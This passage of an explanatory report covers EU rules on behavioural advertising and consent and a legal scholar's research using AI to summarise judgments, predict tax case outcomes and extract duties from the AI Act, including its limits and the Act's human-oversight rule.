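| No company tracks users on other companies' services for behavioural advertising | The DMA restricts this for gatekeepers only, and they may do it with consent |
| People who refuse targeting get fundamental services on the same terms | Gatekeepers that want to combine data must offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative |
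| The same applies to all services, or to any benefit | No general ban; the GDPR's presumption remains |

The DSA also contains two bans that overlap with the study's concerns. Even with consent, platforms may not target advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data or by profiling users they know to be minors. Consent usually does lift the DMA's bans, and *DMA's Consent Moment and its Relationship with the GDPR* (2024) explains that the DMA takes its definition of consent from the GDPR. The old problems with consent therefore return. Vicinanza (2026), in *User Autonomy and Algorithmic Recommendations under the Digital Services Act*, considers the new rules an important step, but doubts that they will work well in practice and finds that users still have few ways to shape what platforms recommend.

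Parliament was already discussing several of the same ideas, and the authors took their rule on defaults from its draft report, so none of this shows that the study influenced legislators.

The sharpest dispute has been over "pay or consent", in which a user must either accept tracking or buy a subscription. In July 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled against Meta in the company's case against Germany's competition authority. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that companies could no longer treat behavioural advertising as their own legitimate interest and turned to consent instead. Galli, Sartor and Lagioia had reached much the same view of legitimate interest in 2022. But the Court also said that people who refuse tracking must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta began selling ad-free subscriptions in November 2023.

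The study's third restriction would have ruled this out by requiring social networks to serve people who refuse targeting on the same terms as everyone else. EU authorities have moved partly towards this position. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, advised that large platforms offering only these two choices would usually fail to obtain valid consent. It suggested a free version with less intrusive advertising, much like one of the study's options. A year later the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA for offering users only the two choices, and in December 2025 Meta committed to offering a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026.

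Smaller publishers can still try to justify "pay or consent" case by case. Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) still lists the limits of the consent model among the reasons for new regulation in its 2025 position paper, *Perspectives for the Regulation of Personalised Advertising*.

The EU's political advertising rules have had a larger effect than their wording suggests. By the time they applied in full in October 2025, Google and Meta had decided to stop carrying political advertising in the EU. Galli, Sartor and Lagioia had conceded that their own, stricter rule would limit political information, but they did not discuss the possibility that platforms would withdraw.

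In 2022 Galli, Sartor and Lagioia expected a new ePrivacy Regulation soon, but the Commission abandoned it in 2025. On 19 November of that year, according to the advocacy group Check My Ads (2025), the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. Websites would have to let people refuse cookies with one click, wait six months before asking again and eventually follow a preference set in the browser. These rules are close to the defaults and software agents in the study. Media companies would not have to follow the browser setting, so a newspaper could keep asking each reader for consent.

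## How does he use AI to analyse law, and what limits does he see?

Galli and his colleagues use AI to find arguments in judgments, summarise judgments and list the duties in legislation. He thinks that such tools can help lawyers decide what to read, but that judges must still do the reasoning.

Galli first used AI to analyse contracts. From October to December 2019, while writing his thesis on consumer law, he worked at the EUI on CLAUDETTE, a project led by Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz and Giovanni Sartor to detect unfair contract clauses automatically. Lawyers marked probably unfair clauses in online terms of service, such as one that lets a company change the contract whenever it likes, and the software learned to flag similar wording. CLAUDETTE combines his two subjects, consumer protection and the use of AI to analyse law.

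### Finding arguments and predicting outcomes

Galli next helped to coordinate two projects on courts. ADELE, funded by the EU, ran until July 2023, and LAILA, an Italian project on legal analytics, ran until February 2024. The teams wanted software that could find the arguments in a judgment and predict how a case would end.

Such software needs examples labelled by lawyers. In a chapter of Santin, Fidelangeli and Contissa's *A computational approach to VAT case law* (2025), Marco Billi, Galli and Contissa describe how ADELE produced them. Legal experts first read judgments to see how courts structure them, argue and cite, then wrote guidelines on what to mark and tagged the texts in stages. For part of the work, two people tagged the same documents independently and the team measured how often they agreed. The software can't learn a stable pattern if lawyers disagree about whether a sentence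 is a premise or a conclusion.

In 2022 Galli, Giulia Grundler and seven colleagues published *Predicting outcomes of Italian VAT decisions*. They used 226 annotated decisions on value added tax (VAT) by Italy's regional tax commissions, which heard appeals. They trained traditional classifiers, much simpler than today's language models, to predict whether the court had upheld or rejected a request, and compared how informative different parts of a decision were.

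The software used text from the finished decision, so this was not a forecast in the ordinary sense. The judge had already chosen which facts to mention and how to present each side's arguments, often in a way that pointed to the result. A lawyer estimating her chances before the hearing has only the parties' documents. The study is better evidence of how much a judgment's wording reveals about its outcome than of how well a computer can predict a new case.

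### Summaries of tax judgments

When the PRODIGIT project began, only a small share of the judgments of Italy's lower tax courts existed in digital form, and even tax judges had trouble finding the rest. The finance ministry was preparing a public database of all of them, which would soon contain more judgments than anyone could read. *La sommarizzazione delle sentenze tributarie di merito nel progetto PRODIGIT* (Pisano, Fidelangeli and colleagues, 2024) describes the search engine and summaries that its seven authors, including Galli, built for the database. The search engine accepts questions in ordinary language, and the short summaries help users choose which judgments to read in full. The seven also published an English account of the work, *The Summarization of Italian Tax-Law Decisions* (Fidelangeli, Galli and colleagues, 2025).

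Italian lawyers already use the *massima*, a short statement of the legal principle in an important judgment. An office of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, writes these for selected cases. PRODIGIT's summaries were meant for every judgment. They include the facts but give more space to the law.

The team chose judgments on registration tax, which people pay on deeds and contracts, because these judgments are fairly short and rarely involve other taxes. It collected 712 appeal judgments on disputed topics, 1,000 first-instance judgments and another 1,260 appeal judgments from 2023. Software masked references to the people involved, and a separate team checked samples of its output.

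An extractive summary copies the most important sentences from the judgment. It adds nothing false, but it may leave something out or be nearly as long as the original. An abstractive summary is new text, which is shorter and easier to read but may contain invented details. An earlier study of Indian judgments found mistakes in dates and names in such summaries.

Tax experts compared the techniques without knowing which one had produced which summary. In the first round, about a dozen experts assessed seven extractive and four abstractive techniques on three judgments each, and preferred the abstractive ones. In the second, 43 experts rated GPT-4 higher than IT5, a model trained specifically for Italian, although the team had thought a specialised model might be more precise and fluent. In the third, which tested GPT-4 alone, the experts found "combined" summaries the most correct and complete.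 GPT-4 produces these by writing each part separately and then joining the parts.

Computer scientists and legal informatics scholars, including staff from the ministry's IT company, handled the language software and prepared the prompts. Tax lawyers supervised the choice of judgments, assessed the summaries and suggested improvements. Some of the experts in the final validation had not taken part in the development.

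The experts' ratings measure which summaries lawyers prefer, but not whether the summaries help readers choose the right judgments. For example, Italian courts have disagreed about whether a penalty clause in a contract is taxed separately. A summary could state the court's principle correctly but omit the wording of the clause, which might distinguish the case from the one a judge is deciding. She could then skip a judgment she needed, or follow one that did not apply. Longer judgments that involve several taxes would probably also be harder to summarise than the ones the team chose.

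The business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the database received €8 million of EU funding and went online with about 329,000 decisions, but technical problems delayed the AI part. According to the newspaper, the ministry has since added rulings of the Court of Cassation and the Constitutional Court and is preparing a chatbot search.

### Sentences that courts repeat

When courts interpret a rule on VAT, they often reuse a sentence from earlier case law, sometimes word for word. Members of the POLINE project, which ran from January 2024 to December 2025, call these sentences Judicial Interpretative Formulas. They used language models and other text-analysis methods to extract the formulas from judgments of the EU Court of Justice and of courts in Bulgaria, Italy and Sweden. They also built a pilot tool that combines a database with a map of the links between judgments.

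The lawyers had to decide what counted as a formula before anyone could extract one. They first used the term "judicial principle of law", but replaced it with one that better suited European and national legal systems. Galli and Contissa wrote the project book's chapter on legal interpretation, which covers coding rules by hand, annotating judgments and writing prompts, all of which require someone to interpret the law before the computer can process it.

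### One article of the AI Act, step by step

A company that has to comply with the AI Act must first find out which of the Act's many provisions apply to it. In their 2026 paper, Galli and colleagues automate this in four stages, using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Article 61(2) illustrates the method. It requires that when people take part in real-world tests of AI systems, their informed consent "shall be dated and documented" and they or their legal representative receive a copy.

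First, a program searches the Act for words such as "shall" and "must". It finds "shall" in Article 61(2) and saves the sentence with the surrounding paragraph and any provisions it cites.

The language model then classifies the statement by type. "Shall" can create a duty, but it can also introduce a definition or set up an institution, as in the rule on who sits on the European AI Board. The model labels Article 61(2) an obligation and gives a reason.

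In the third stage the model splits the sentence into two duties, one to date and document the consent and one to hand over the copy. It breaks each duty down into its elements and records where it found each one. This is its answer for the first duty:

| Element | Model's answer | Source given by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Obligation of action, which requires someone to do something | None required |
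| Addressee (who must act) | The provider or its legal representative | Background knowledge |
| Predicate (what to do) | "Shall be dated and documented" | The sentence |
| Target (what it concerns) | The informed consent | The sentence |
| Specification (how to do it) | None | None |
| Pre-condition | The person has freely consented before the test | The surrounding text |
| Beneficiary | The people tested or their legal representative | The sentence |

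Finally, the duty goes into a knowledge graph, a network in which a line labelled with the duty connects the provider to the people tested. A second layer groups different names for the same kind of actor, so a search for "provider" finds all the duties of providers.

Two of the table's answers are questionable, although it looks convincing. The model reported that the sentence states who benefits from the duty to date and document the consent, but it had inferred this. The sentence names the people tested only as recipients of the copy. The addressee is too narrow, because the Act also allows prospective providers, which have not yet put a system on the market, to run such tests. A start-up that relied on the table might conclude that the duty did not apply to it.

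### How accurate is the method?

Legal experts and computer scientists wrote the prompts together. Five legal scholars, four doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher, then checked the results for 60 sentences. Two of the students reviewed each sentence, and the postdoctoral researcher reviewed them all and settled disagreements. The model classified 93% of the sentences correctly. It was right more than 99% of the time about the type of duty, the addressee and the predicate, but only 89% of the time about the target. Because the test covered only 60 sentences, the true rate of correct classification could plausibly be between about 84% and 97%.

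The paper also reports Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between reviewers, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. Alpha was only 0.29 for classifying sentences, and slightly below zero for addressees, predicates and beneficiaries. Galli and his co-authors conclude from the negative values that the experts consistently applied different criteria.

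The negative values have a simpler explanation. Suppose two reviewers check 60 answers and each marks a different one as wrong. They agree on 58 of the 60, yet alpha is about −0.01, because when almost every answer is marked correct, chance alone would produce about as much agreement. The negative values are therefore weak evidence of a real dispute.

A bigger problem is that the reviewers only marked the model's answers as right or wrong. They did not first list the duties themselves, so the test can't show how many duties the method missed. A duty worded without "shall" or a similar term would never reach the model. The team compared selected provisions with the French and German versions of the Act and found no substantial omissions, which is reassuring but is not a full count.

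The 729 items in the paper are sentences that might contain a duty. The model classified 603 of them as obligations and 31 as prohibitions, and then found 862 separate duties, because one sentence can contain several. The European Commission has the most duties, 136 according to the abstract and 146 according to the table of addressees, followed by providers with 93. The finding that much of the Act regulates public bodies holds with either figure.

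The team thinks the method would work on other laws with minimal changes. When Dal Pont and colleagues tried it in 2025, it worked well on the AI Act, but they had difficulties with the GDPR and the DSA.

### What a forecast leaves out

In 2023, Galli and Sartor published a critical assessment of predictive justice, the use of statistics or AI to forecast case outcomes. Galli's 2025 book, *L'analisi automatica delle decisioni giudiziali*, covers the automated analysis of court decisions more generally. In a 2025 chapter, Billi, Galli and Contissa explain why a forecast cannot replace a judge's reasoning.

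A predictive system looks for correlations between features of past cases and their results. These features may include the type of claim, the arguments, and possibly the identity of the judge or the parties. A judge has to show that the winning argument is stronger than the losing one, or that the objections to it fail. The three authors write that legal decisions depend as much on the reasoning as on the outcome, so a court should not use a system that cannot explain its results.

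Suppose eight out of ten similar tax appeals have failed. A taxpayer's lawyer can use that figure to decide whether to settle. But it gives the judge no reason to reject the appeal, because the taxpayer may have the same good argument as those who won. If judges followed such figures, they would also base new decisions on past mistakes and prejudices. And a party who cannot find out how the software reached its result will struggle to challenge it, which threatens the right to a fair trial.

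Billi, Galli and Contissa still think predictions can help judges compare their decisions with those of their colleagues. A judge could safely use a prediction this way after forming her own view. An unexpected result would then be a reason to reread the case, but not to change the decision.

They worry most about judges who use AI to draft judgments and gradually stop checking the text. They are more positive about summaries and search, though these can influence a judge too. People read the first results on a list more closely, and a precedent that the search misses drops out of the analysis. Language models can also invent cases or misdescribe real ones. A judge can reasonably use a summary to decide what to read next, but should read the full judgment before relying on it.

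### Who has to supervise the machine?

Contissa and Galli discuss the AI Act's rule on human oversight in their 2025 conference paper, whose title means "Conflicting autonomies". The rule applies to systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, because the Act treats them as high-risk. The people supervising such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and override it.

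The duty also gave the extraction team a good example of a sentence that is hard to analyse. Article 14 says oversight measures "shall be commensurate with the risks", but this phrase does not specify who must act. Galli and colleagues call this an obligation of being, which describes how something must be and leaves the reader to work out who is responsible. They suggest the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under the rest of the sentence, however, the provider must also build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A judge's ability to supervise software used in court therefore depends partly on the provider's earlier decisions.

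### The case for using these tools more widely

Without AI, a judgment often gets no summary at all. Until 2023, regional offices wrote *massime* for the lower tax courts, but only voluntarily and for selected judgments. Tax professionals pressed the ministry to open its database so that both sides in a dispute would have equal access to the case law, but a small firm gains little from access if it has no time to search hundreds of thousands of decisions. Similarly, an imperfect list of duties under the AI Act can help a company that would otherwise not read the Act, provided someone checks the entries that matter to the company.

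In *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, Baldwin (2026) cites the team's work on extracting obligations and combines language models with knowledge graphs to answer questions about AI rules. Software can reduce the risk of invented citations by comparing a model's references with those a separate program finds in the judgment.

Some of the findings are already dated, because the PRODIGIT team tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and far stronger models have replaced both. Error rates from that time probably overstate how often a good model errs today, and a current model may not need to write a summary in separate parts. The team's preference for short judgments may also matter less, since newer models can process much longer texts. Galli and his co-authors expected stronger models to do at least as well as Llama 3.3 at extracting duties. The chapter's claim that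 open models often perform worse than closed ones needs retesting, because open models have improved a great deal.

Even a better model would miss any duty that the keyword search did not pass on to it, and its summaries would still leave out facts because they are meant to be short. Newer models can give reasons for a predicted outcome, which partly answers the complaint that a forecast contains none, but the judge still has to decide whether those reasons are good. Over-reliance may even become more likely as the software improves, because a judge who has found no mistakes in a hundred summaries is less likely to check the next one.
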